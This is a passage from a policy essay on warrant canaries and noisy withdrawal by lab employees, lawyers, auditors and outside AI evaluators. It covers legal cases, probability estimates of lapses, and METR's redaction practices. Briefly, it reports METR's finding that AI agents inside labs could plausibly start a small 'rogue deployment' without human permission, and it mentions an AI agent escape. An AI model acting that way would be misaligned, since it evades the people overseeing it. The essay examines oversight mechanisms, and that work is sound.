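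But if a court may punish a company for no longer updating its canary, the company can avoid punishment only by publishing something false. The compelled-lie argument therefore applies to punishing silence as well as to directly ordering the company to keep publishing. A judge might reply that the company created this problem by promising regular updates.

No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether the US government can force a company to keep publishing a canary or punish it for stopping. Schneier pointed out that courts might be considering the question in secret. A company that publishes a canary takes a legal risk that its lawyers cannot estimate well.

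### How governments responded

The American government has mostly tried to control what companies can reveal about the number of orders. Until 2014 it treated all such figures as classified. After Snowden's disclosures and requests from technology companies, it agreed to let them publish ranges, and Congress wrote a version of this into law in 2015 as 50 U.S.C. 1874. The ranges cover NSLs and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), some of which let the government read messages. A company under a gag can choose among four kinds of report, according to the text on FindLaw:

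| How often | Lowest band | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 0–999 | NSLs, FISA orders for contents and FISA orders for other data, separately, with some further detail |
| Twice a year | 0–499 | NSLs, FISA orders for contents and FISA orders for other data, separately |
| Twice a year | 0–249 | All NSLs and FISA orders together |
| Once a year | 0–99 | All NSLs and FISA orders together |

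The lowest reporting band in every option starts at zero. The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023) gives the example of a company that has received one FISA order for contents, three for other data and no NSLs. Under the second option, the company would report "0–499" for all three categories. It may not state that it has received no NSLs, so a reader cannot distinguish it from a company that has received 400 NSLs.

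The law also delays when companies can publish these figures. An annual report in bands of 100 must cover a year that ended at least a year before publication. In the two most detailed reports, a company must wait 540 days after receiving its first FISA order for a new product before including that order.

A company that has never received an order is not under a gag, so the bands do not stop it from saying it has received none. If it later switches from "none" to "0–99", a careful reader learns about as much as she would from a missing canary. The bands are much better at hiding whether a company has received any orders of a given kind when it has never published a canary, or when it has received one kind of order and wants to deny receiving another.

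CREDO Mobile, a phone company, and Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, challenged the gags on five NSLs they received between 2011 and 2013. A federal judge in San Francisco held the law unconstitutional in 2013 but upheld it after Congress amended it in 2015. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the later ruling in July 2017, in a case often called *Under Seal v. Sessions*, and issued an amended opinion in 2022. The judges applied strict scrutiny to the gags and found them narrowly tailored enough, partly because an official must assess each recipient individually and a court can review the result.

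The companies also argued that the bands forced a recipient of fewer than 500 NSLs to assert falsely that it might have received none. The judges declined to "quibble with the particular ranges selected by Congress". This seems to be the closest an American court has come to the question of compelled lies, but it did not reach that question. A company can choose not to report at all, and "0–499" is literally true of a company that has received three letters, while "We have received no national security letters" would be false.

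The ruling weakened one of Wexler's arguments. She thought that an order forcing a company to keep publishing its canary might face a stricter test than the gag, so a company could lose its challenge to the gag and still win the right to stop publishing the canary. The Ninth Circuit applied the strict test to gags too, and upheld them. Wexler had predicted that a court that upheld gags under that test would be unlikely to make an exception for canaries, although she also thought judges might object more to forcing a company to lie than to forcing it to stay silent.

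In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the NSLs and FISA orders it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact numbers, including zero where that was true, or narrower ranges starting at one, such as 1–24. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, though it would let Twitter tell its users that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them. Twitter sued in October 2014.

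The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in March 2023, more than eight years later. The judges relied mainly on classified statements from FBI officials that Twitter's lawyers could not see, even though one of the lawyers had passed a security check for that purpose. They accepted that exact figures would help foreign adversaries work out which services the government was watching and which were safe to use. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose lawyers had represented CREDO and Cloudflare, called the Ninth Circuit's ruling a new low in judicial deference to claims of national security.

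Twitter had asked to publish true statements, so the judges did not have to decide whether the government could demand a false one. But their reasoning would help the government in a case about a canary, because if a spy can benefit from learning that a service has received no orders, he can also benefit from learning that it has just received its first.

Australia took a simpler approach. A 1995 law on telephone interception made it illegal to disclose the "existence or non-existence" of an interception warrant, and in 2015 parliament applied the same wording to warrants for journalists' phone and internet records. An Australian provider therefore breaks the law if it announces that it has received no such warrant. Because it cannot legally start a canary, the government never has to force it to lie. A similar American law would probably face a serious First Amendment challenge, because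 it would silence companies that have had no contact with the government and are telling the truth.

### How to read a missing canary

Even if the law lets a canary die, its readers have to work out why it died. A company might have received an order, but someone might also have forgotten to update the page. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a reader should conclude. The probability that an order arrived, given that the canary is missing, is:

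P(order | missing) = P(missing | order) × P(order) ÷ [P(missing | order) × P(order) + P(missing | no order) × P(no order)]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company received an order this year. A company that receives an order has a 90 percent chance of stopping publication of its canary, and one that doesn't has a 5 percent chance of letting it lapse anyway. Among 1,000 such companies, 100 receive orders and 90 of those stop publishing. Of the other 900, 45 stop by accident. That makes 135 missing canaries, of which 90 (67 percent) are real warnings.

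If innocent lapses happen 20 percent of the time, the 90 real warnings are mixed with 180 accidents, and the probability that a missing canary means the company received an order falls to 33 percent. The company then probably did not receive an order, though an order is more likely than it seemed before the canary disappeared.

The starting estimate matters just as much. If only 1 percent of companies like this one receive orders, a missing canary implies about a 15 percent chance that the company received one, even with the lower rate of accidents. If half of the companies that receive orders comply by continuing to publish a false canary, the probability in the first example falls from 67 to 53 percent. A published canary also becomes less reassuring, because about 5.5 percent of the companies still publishing would be hiding an order, compared with about 1 percent before.

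Apple's canary shows how accidents can mislead people. On 18 September 2014, the news site Gigaom reported that the statement about Section 215 was missing from Apple's two most recent transparency reports, and observers speculated that the company had received an order. Wexler thinks Apple had probably just changed the format of its reports. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed when the first of the two reports left the statement out.

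Riseup, a collective that provides email to activists, let its canary lapse in the autumn of 2016 because it had received sealed warrants. In February 2017, when it was able to explain, Riseup disclosed that the FBI had wanted information about two accounts, one linked to an extortion ring and the other to ransomware. Some users had spent months fearing surveillance of political activists, which was much broader than what the FBI had sought. Riseup later resumed updating its canary but dropped the statement that it was under no gag order, which made the canary less informative.

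Companies sometimes explain why they removed a canary, but the explanation may not help much. Silent Circle, a maker of secure phones, called the removal of its canary in 2016 a business decision. That may have been true, but a company under a gag could have said the same. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, was more direct. In February 2024, it removed the canary from its website and explained in the site's public code history that it had received a voluntary enquiry from a state authority that required confidentiality.

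A reader can improve her estimate by asking the company about the missing canary. A company that forgot to publish its statement can post a new one the same day. In the first example, if 80 percent of the companies with innocent lapses did so when asked, only 9 accidents would remain alongside the 90 real warnings, and the probability that a company whose canary was still missing had received an order would be 91 percent. This assumes that no company with an order revives its canary to avoid suspicion. Huffman's refusal to comment made it more likely that Reddit had received an order, since he could have explained an editing mistake in one sentence.

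Few customers will check a canary every month, so in 2015 EFF, the Calyx Institute and several other organisations launched Canary Watch, a website that listed known canaries and recorded when they changed or disappeared. In May 2016 the group stopped adding canaries and monitoring those already listed. The organisers said the project had achieved its aim of drawing attention to secret orders, but EFF also acknowledged that software could not reliably detect when a canary had been withdrawn, because every company worded and published its canary differently.

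## Canaries signed by lab employees

A lab employee could copy the warrant canary by publishing a dated statement every month, such as "As of 1 December, I know of no serious incident that my employer has failed to report." If she learned of one, she would stop publishing the statement. But her duty of confidentiality comes from a contract, and the best legal argument for warrant canaries applies only to governments.

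### What a private contract can forbid

The First Amendment limits the state's power to make people speak, but it does not stop private parties from agreeing on what one of them will say. A lab could therefore forbid its staff to publish canaries, or to withdraw one without permission.

An employee might reply that a court is part of the state, so a judge who enforced such a contract would be compelling speech. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1991, when it held that the First Amendment did not shield two newspapers from a lawsuit by a source they had promised not to name. The newspapers had accepted the restriction themselves, but they had promised only to withhold a name, not to publish something false.

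Banking rules show how a contract could ban canaries. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government and keep the reports secret. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010), a rule from the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, also requires banks to keep secret any document stating that they have not filed a report. Otherwise, a bank that handed over such documents for companies B and C but not for company A might reveal a report on A "by negative implication". If a lab copied this rule into its contracts, an employee would be in breach as soon as she first published a canary, even though nothing was wrong.

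If an agreement does not mention canaries, the lab would have to argue that letting one lapse counts as disclosure. No court appears to have decided this for a private contract. The closest case may be that of Patrick Snay, a former headmaster in Florida who settled a claim against his school and promised to keep even the settlement's existence secret. He told his daughter, who boasted about it on Facebook. An appeal court held that he had broken his promise, and he forfeited $80,000, according to the legal site JD Supra. Snay used words, but judges who consider what a clause was meant to prevent could treat a prearranged silence the same way. OpenAI's old exit agreement barred signers from disclosing its terms "directly or indirectly", which would have made it easier for a judge to reach that conclusion.

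The employee's public policy defence is strongest if the lab insists that she keep signing after she has learned of an incident, because courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to deceive other people. The defence is much weaker against a ban on all canaries, because that only requires her to stay silent.

She could also argue that the term is unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed on someone with no real chance to negotiate. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers might have met that test. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that the company gave departing staff as little as seven days to sign and discouraged at least one from consulting a lawyer. A well-paid researcher who had weeks to read an ordinary contract before joining would have a weaker case.

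The best protection for an employee who stops signing her canary is the practical difficulty of suing her. To win damages, the lab would have to prove that she stopped on purpose (she might have been on holiday), that her silence conveyed something confidential and that it caused a loss. By suing, the lab would also show everyone that the silence meant something.

Even if a breach is proven, she may lose little. In the English case *Duchy Farm Kennels Ltd v Steels* (Gullick, 2020), a former employee knowingly broke the confidentiality clause in his settlement, but his old employer still had to pay him. The judge left room for a different result where an agreement expressly makes confidentiality essential, according to Edwin Coe's *Consequences of a Breach of the Confidentiality Clause in a Settlement Agreement*. Snay, by contrast, lost his money because his agreement spelled out that penalty.

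However, a lab can dismiss an employee instead of suing, and American employers can usually do this without proving anything in court, as OpenAI did with the three safety researchers in October 2026. California's section 1102.5 would probably not protect an employee whose canary addressed the general public.

Even an invalid ban might deter an employee, because she may not know it is invalid. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping confidentiality agreements could have this effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*.

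### The 2024 canaries for OpenAI

The only organised attempt at something like an employee canary covered former employees. On 30 May 2024, less than two weeks after the press revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The post listed former staff who might have signed them, only five of whom had publicly reported being released.

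The post invited anyone who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so in a comment or an email, and aysja would update the list. Unlike a warrant canary, the method did not require anyone to publish a statement in advance. It relied on contrast, because if Bob and Joe say that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

aysja worried most about people whose new jobs involved judging AI companies. An early version of the post counted at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations. They included the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the chief technology officer of its British counterpart and the head of governance at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The post argued that the public could hardly trust such people to evaluate AI if they were legally barred from criticising a leading lab. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI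 employee, answered that criticising companies was not part of most of these jobs, and that people in them often avoid it anyway so as not to seem partisan.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute, Chris Painter of METR and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service replied that they had never signed. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, had signed but had recently been released. aysja removed all four from the list of people in sensitive roles.

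The method can fail when a secrecy clause keeps people from saying they have been released. One person who replied had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and received an email that cancelled the ban on criticism but not the clause that kept the agreement itself secret. They concluded that even saying "OpenAI released me" might be a breach, and said nothing in public until the company gave permission. Other former staff got a broader email in which OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. Barnes was unsure how much legal force her own email had, since the agreement required both sides to sign any change.

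Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had exposed the agreements, thought most of the silence was innocent. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them from the agreements. Everyone she knew of who had signed after 2019 had received the release email, except people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. Hilton suggested that some former employees stayed quiet because they still feared retaliation, some were taking their time, and many did not want to be linked to a controversy or to criticise their old employer. aysja accepted this for ordinary staff but still found it odd that people in policy and evaluation roles had not cleared up the matter.

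Piper's argument is more convincing, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose 500 people signed and OpenAI released all but 50. If 12 of the released people say they were released, the chance that a given silent person is still bound rises only from 10 percent to 10.2 percent. If 360 say so, it rises to 36 percent. The method works only if most of the released people speak, and most had little reason to.

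Garrett Baker, a LessWrong user, ran a prediction market called *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence* (2024) on whether nine people with sensitive jobs would turn out to be free. He confirmed Irving, Barnes and Painter. Traders gave each of the other six a 59 to 70 percent chance, even Zwetsloot, who told aysja that he had never signed.

Even full participation would have revealed only who could not criticise OpenAI, not whether they knew of any danger. Barnes wrote that ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to suppress safety criticism. She added that fear of a financial penalty had never influenced her. She wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so labs would trust her with confidential information. An employee who thinks like this might refuse to use a canary even if a lawyer told her it was safe.

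### What current staff could sign

A social media user called Prerat proposed a more conventional canary in May 2024. Everyone would keep a web page stating that they were not under a secret agreement, and would take it down if they signed one. Readers of *OpenAI Fallout* suggested adding dates and a promise to update the statement at least once a year, and a few posted their own versions. Such pages might have revealed secret agreements at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. AIWI notes that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, which it later removed from its standard agreements. At least one former Anthropic employee said that theirs had explicitly been secret.

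No frontier lab appears to have adopted a canary for its staff, and no organised group of lab employees appears to have started one. Finding signers might not be the main obstacle. In 2026, 1,224 frontier lab employees signed an open letter about being able to slow AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that letter, and employees signed it only once, whereas signers of a canary would have to decide each month whether to sign again.

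The wording would determine both what readers learn and how much risk the signer takes:

| Statement | What a lapse suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "I know of no serious incident that the company has not reported to the authorities." | The signer has learned of a hidden incident | Comes closest to disclosing a confidential fact |
| "No one has restricted my access to the board this month." | Managers are keeping a safety employee away from the directors | Most employees never had such access |
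| "I have signed no agreement whose existence I cannot mention." | The company has imposed a secret gag | Unrelated to whether any model is dangerous |
| "I have no safety concern that I have been unable to raise." | Some kind of dispute | Could be a looming disaster or a quarrel with a manager |

The statement about the board is probably the best compromise for senior safety staff. It concerns how the company treats the signer, not what its models can do, so a lapse reveals nothing useful to a competitor or a hacker. An overseer can easily follow up on a lapse by asking the directors to meet the signer. The incident statement would be more valuable to a regulator, but a lab could plausibly argue that withdrawing it discloses exactly what the contract protects.

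Readers can also learn something from who stops signing. If the only person who stops is someone who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, readers can easily guess the subject of the concern. Signers should therefore have jobs that would let them notice a problem without revealing too precisely what it is. For hidden use of large computing clusters, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the engineers who do the work, the officials who order it and the staff who manage the cluster. These staff might make the best signers, since they could see the activity without having planned it.

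### How many lapses should count

People forget things, go on leave and change jobs. Suppose 20 employees sign each month, and each has a 2 percent chance of lapsing for an innocent reason. Departures alone would produce that rate if about a fifth of the signers left the company each year. The chance that all 20 sign in a given month is 0.98^20, or 67 percent, so at least one person lapses innocently in 33 percent of months. If overseers treated every lapse as a warning, they would have a false alarm about every three months.

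At least two people lapse innocently in only 6 percent of months, or about once every 17 months. An overseer who waits for two lapses would therefore have far fewer false alarms, but would also miss more real problems. Suppose each signer who knows of a problem has an even chance of daring to stop. Leaving accidental lapses aside, the chance of a warning is:

| Signers who know | If one lapse is enough | If two are needed |
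|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 81% |

Labs tend to restrict their most sensitive information to a few people, so the threshold of two is hardest to meet when a warning may matter most. It also gives the first person to stop signing a reason to hesitate, because she takes a risk that achieves nothing unless someone else stops too.

Reminders may be a better solution. If the canary's host wrote to everyone who missed a month, and 80 percent of those who lapsed innocently then signed, the rate of innocent lapses would fall from 2 to 0.4 percent. About 8 percent of months would then have at least one innocent lapse, nearly as few as with a threshold of two lapses, and one signer could still raise the alarm alone. But a signer who ignores a reminder cannot easily claim that she forgot, which gives the lab better evidence against her.

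These figures hold only if innocent lapses are independent. Several people may fail to sign in the same month because of a holiday or a warning from the legal department, so even two or three lapses may mean little.

The number of lapses that should count as a warning also depends on how the overseer would respond. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which discusses how states could detect banned research, suggests that even weak or unreliable signals can usefully prompt further investigation. A regulator could respond to one lapse with a discreet phone call and save a formal inquiry for two or more.

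### How each side could game it

A lab's simplest tactic against canaries is to make employees keep signing. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI employee William Saunders imagines a company that invites staff to post every month about its safety work, "warts and all", but quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, so only praise appears. Canaries would be just as vulnerable, and the pressure need not come from managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research finding that groups behave more dishonestly when they share a reward, and warns that a model launch or a rising company valuation could be such a reward. A signer who stops just before her employer goes public may cost her colleagues a great deal of money.

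A lab could also keep the statements true by moving signers away from sensitive work. An engineer who no longer sees test results can honestly write that she knows of no incident. To prevent this, each signer could add that she had worked on pre-release testing that month, so that a transfer would also end her canary. But labs reorganise often, so this condition would produce more false alarms.

Employees could misuse canaries too. Signers who stop don't have to say why, so all 20 could stop over a pay dispute without anyone lying. Lab staff have made collective threats before. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned after dismissing Sam Altman. If staff once withdrew their canaries as a bargaining tactic, the lab could dismiss every later lapse as the same tactic. The lab could create a similar excuse by telling all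 signers, on legal advice, to stop on the same day.

If a canary's wording is vague, managers can decide that an escape by an AI agent was not "serious", and an employee can stop signing over something trivial. A legal definition would be clearer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, so an employee could declare that she knew of none that her company had failed to report on time. But if she stopped signing, she would be signaling a suspected violation of the law, which section 1102.5 already lets her report to the authorities in full. She needs a canary most for dangers that break no law, and for those she has no statutory definition to use.

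## Withdrawals by lawyers, auditors and outside reviewers

Like lab employees, lawyers and auditors learn secrets they are not allowed to disclose. They can sometimes warn outsiders by withdrawing if a client will not stop breaking the law. The outside evaluators who now examine AI labs could do the same, but their contracts may let a lab hide that an evaluation ended early.

### Noisy withdrawal by lawyers

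In a noisy withdrawal, a professional resigns and disowns earlier work, which warns outsiders without giving the reason. The practice entered American legal ethics as a compromise. In 1983 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, adopted model rules of conduct that most states later followed. Many members thought the rules were too strict because they barred lawyers from revealing most client fraud, so an attached comment allowed a lawyer who resigned to announce her resignation and disown any opinion or document she had written.

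Suppose a lawyer assures a bank in writing that her client owns three warehouses, then learns that they do not exist. She may not be free to tell the bank about the fraud, but she can write that she no longer represents the client and that she withdraws her earlier letter. The bank then knows which document to distrust and will probably check whether the warehouses exist.

In November 2002, after the collapse of Enron, the SEC proposed making such withdrawals compulsory for lawyers who represent companies before it. In section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress had just told the agency to make these lawyers report evidence of serious violations "up the ladder", first to the chief legal officer or chief executive and then to the board. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), Congress had not explicitly required noisy withdrawal,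 but the agency thought it an important part of an effective reporting system.

The proposed duty applied to a lawyer who had reported a violation internally and received no appropriate response. She also had to have good reason to believe that the violation was continuing or about to happen, and that it would probably do substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. A lawyer from an outside firm would then have had to:

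1. stop representing the company at once, citing "professional considerations";
2. tell the SEC in writing, within one business day, that she had withdrawn for that reason;
3. promptly disown any document filed with the SEC that she had helped to prepare and believed might be materially false or misleading.

An in-house lawyer could keep her job, but she too had to disown the documents. These steps were optional if the violation was already over. If a lawyer left, the company would also have had to tell her replacement why.

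"Professional considerations" is a vague phrase that might ordinarily refer to an unpaid bill. Under a compulsory rule, though, a lawyer who sent the SEC this notice would be telling it that she had found what looked like a serious violation and that the board had not dealt with it. The agency would know where to start looking without her handing over any confidential documents.

### Why the SEC did not adopt it

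More people wrote to oppose the proposal than to support it, according to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003). Some argued that the agency had no authority to impose it. Lawyers abroad objected that it would make them break their own countries' laws.

The profession's main argument was that the rule would damage clients' trust in their lawyers. The American Bar Association (2002) predicted that compliance with the law would fall because clients would stop confiding in the people who could advise them to comply. The American Bar Association (2003) later added that companies would avoid asking lawyers about borderline questions, and that lawyers would quit early to escape the duty, just when their clients most needed advice. A lawyer might also withdraw over a violation that never happened, and her departure could hurt shareholders.

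Three law professors, Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), supported the rule. They expected lawyers to use it rarely, but thought boards would behave better if everyone knew the company's lawyers would have to leave noisily. If a lawyer could only "exit quietly without any signal to anyone", they wrote, the illegal conduct might continue indefinitely. They also wanted the replacement lawyer to have a duty to ask about earlier reports, so that a company could not just hire someone who would ask fewer questions.

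In January 2003 the SEC proposed an alternative in which the company, not the lawyer, would announce the withdrawal in a public filing within two business days. The lawyer would need stronger evidence before she had to leave, and she would no longer have to disown anything. This removed much of the lawyer's confidentiality problem, since the company would be disclosing its own affairs. The ABA still objected, because a public filing based on a mistake might lower the share price, whereas under the original plan the SEC could have made quiet inquiries first.

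The SEC never adopted either version. Congress had not required one, and most of the profession opposed both. The agency had recently adopted a rule that allowed lawyers to report serious violations to it in some circumstances, and in August 2003 the ABA loosened its model rules in a similar way. These changes probably made a compulsory duty seem less urgent.

The ABA preferred to allow lawyers to give notice rather than require it, so that they could use their own judgment. But having that choice also exposes them to pressure from clients. A lawyer who is required to give notice can tell an angry chief executive that she has no choice, while one who is only allowed to do so has to explain why she wants to. An AI lab employee would face the same difficulty under any scheme that left the decision to her.

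### The auditor's route

Listed companies need an auditor every year, so one that leaves is hard to hide. Congress also gave auditors a compulsory procedure in 1995, in Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor that comes across signs of an illegal act must work through these steps:

1. It decides whether an illegal act has probably occurred and how this might affect the company's accounts.
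2. It tells management, and makes sure that the directors who oversee the audit know, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
3. It reports its conclusions to the whole board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have not dealt with it properly, and their failure would justify a resignation or a departure from the standard audit report.
4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
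5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must either resign or send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day. An auditor that resigns must send the report as well.

The company gets the first chance to notify the SEC, and the auditor acts only if that notice is missing. The law also shields the auditor from private lawsuits over the contents of its report to the SEC. A lab employee whose warrant canary lapses has no such protection, and no law requires anyone to respond to the lapse.

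Auditors' concerns rarely reach the SEC. The Government Accountability Office counted only about 30 Section 10A reports in roughly the first seven years. This may be because the threat of a report leads boards to fix problems at the third step, or because auditors avoid reaching conclusions that would oblige them to report a paying client.

Investors learn about auditors' departures much more often, through Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events. Under Item 4.01, a company has four business days to disclose that its auditor has left and whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. The company must also disclose any serious disagreements with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during roughly the past two years, and certain other warnings, such as the auditor saying it could no longer rely on what managers told it.

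When an auditor leaves, the company must give it a copy of the company's statement about the departure, ask it for a letter telling the SEC whether it agrees, and publish that letter. The auditor can therefore contradict its former client in public, on a set list of questions, without breaching its duty of confidence.

### What the filings tell investors

In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centres, writing that it could no longer rely on statements from the company's management and audit committee. Super Micro disclosed the resignation six days later and said it disagreed with the decision. Its shares lost about a third of their value that day. A committee set up by the board later reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management. In February 2025 a new auditor approved the accounts but found material weaknesses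 in the company's internal controls.

The share price fell by a third in response to the resignation. It is hard to judge whether investors were right to react so strongly, because the new auditor's findings gave some support to both sides.

Most filings about a change of auditor reveal little. Companies do not have to give a reason, and few admit to a disagreement. Accounting research, including a 2000 study by Susan Shu, has found that share prices tend to fall when an auditor resigns, so investors seem to learn something just from who ended the relationship.

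A company can weaken even that. If it expects the auditor to resign, it can dismiss the auditor first, which looks more routine because companies often change auditors to save money. It can also describe a dispute as an early difference of opinion that the two sides resolved once they had all the facts, which the rules do not count as a disagreement. The auditor could object in its letter, but most such letters merely confirm the company's statements about the auditor. An auditor that writes more than it must may quarrel with its former client and worry future ones.

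### METR's redaction statement

Outside evaluators of AI labs have begun to borrow practices from auditors, but they work under contracts rather than a law like Section 10A. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to stop.

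METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its unpublished facts could appear in the public report, but had no right to approve that report as a whole. In a redaction summary statement at the top of the public report, METR said that the companies had removed nothing "important to our conclusions" except where the text noted otherwise.

If a company had insisted on removing something important, METR would have had to qualify the statement, as an auditor qualifies its opinion on a company's accounts. Readers would then have known that the published evidence had a serious gap without learning what had been removed. METR could have given this warning without breaching confidentiality because the companies had agreed to the process beforehand.

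The statement depends on METR's judgment of what is important. METR acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not qualified the statement because of these removals. It had also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered only one company, was more precise. METR staff compared the full text of Anthropic's report with the version for publication, in which Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred. They judged how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons held up, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind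 it. Any outside reviewer could easily ask the same question.

METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, both as first received and after Anthropic revised it. METR published both reviews and the differences between them, so readers could see how its assessment changed.

### Why a silent exit defeats the signal

Any company could leave the Frontier Risk Report's assessment for any reason until it had approved the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not have announced the departure. This was a much larger gap in disclosure than the report's redactions. The redaction statement covers only the companies that took part to the end, so it could be accurate even if another lab had seen its draft report, disliked it and left.

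An example with invented numbers shows how much information this destroys. Of 100 labs, 20 have a serious safety problem. Half of each group joins an assessment, so 10 labs with a problem and 40 without one take part. Eight of the 10 quit when the evaluators find the problem, and 2 of the 40 quit for unrelated reasons.

If everyone can see which labs quit, readers can infer that a lab that quit has an 80 percent chance of having a serious problem. If exits are silent, readers can't tell the 10 labs that quit from the 50 that never joined. They know only that 60 labs are missing from the report. Eighteen of those 60 have a serious problem, or 30 percent, which is not far above the 20 percent that readers would have assumed anyway.

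Readers could still learn something useful from the report about the 40 labs that stayed, since only 2 of them have a problem. But they would be far too optimistic if they took those 40 as typical of the industry.

In explaining why it had offered the option, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this influenced the pilot's design. A lab that fears a public exit may well refuse to take part, which would have left METR with less to report. METR also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. This was probably a reasonable trade for a first attempt, but it becomes harder to defend once companies and governments start to cite such reports as evidence that a lab is safe.

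Evaluators could close the gap by naming the participants at the start. A gentler option would be to publish only the numbers, for example that five companies began and four finished, but there are so few frontier labs that readers would soon guess which one had left. Item 4.01 avoids the recruitment problem because it applies by law to every listed company, so none can escape it by choosing a more accommodating auditor.

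### Who decides what evaluators publish

An outside evaluator that completes its review can still lose control of its findings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted outside evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought in private talks to have significant control over what evaluators could publish.

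The labs were mainly worried that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might take its secrets to a rival. One proposal would have lab employees watch them work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at a second at the same time. That restriction would also make the evaluator more dependent on a single lab, and so less likely to withdraw. Another person told Reuters that the facts a lab most wants to protect can be the same ones that show how risky a model is.

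The labs' positions seem to have shifted during October. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the two sources date the demand for strict control to at least 5 October, and one of them thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked.

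OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts. This resembles METR's redaction statement but depends on the size of a cut rather than its importance. A lab might remove ten harmless pages about its computer systems, or one sentence recording that a safeguard had failed. Evaluators need the right to disclose that a cut was important, however short it was.

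A lab can also refuse an evaluator access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. These refusals became a signal only because journalists found out about them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that, among other things, committed them to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Koch and colleagues note that Trump called it "morally binding". Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

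The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. By the January date, they also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

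The dated commitments also include no promise to announce an auditor's resignation or dismissal. A lab could hire an auditor in December, part with it in March over a disputed finding, hire another in April and still have met its deadline. If the lab's shares were listed, Item 4.01 would require it to disclose the loss of its financial auditor within four business days, but it could keep the loss of its safety auditor secret.

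The companies could easily fix this by agreeing to announce every change of safety auditor within a few days, state whether there had been a disagreement, and publish the auditor's reply. These disclosures would not reveal how a model works.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. But the question is fair, because an evaluator that the lab picks and pays, and that has few other possible clients, has strong reasons not to make a noisy withdrawal.

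### Resignation by lab employees

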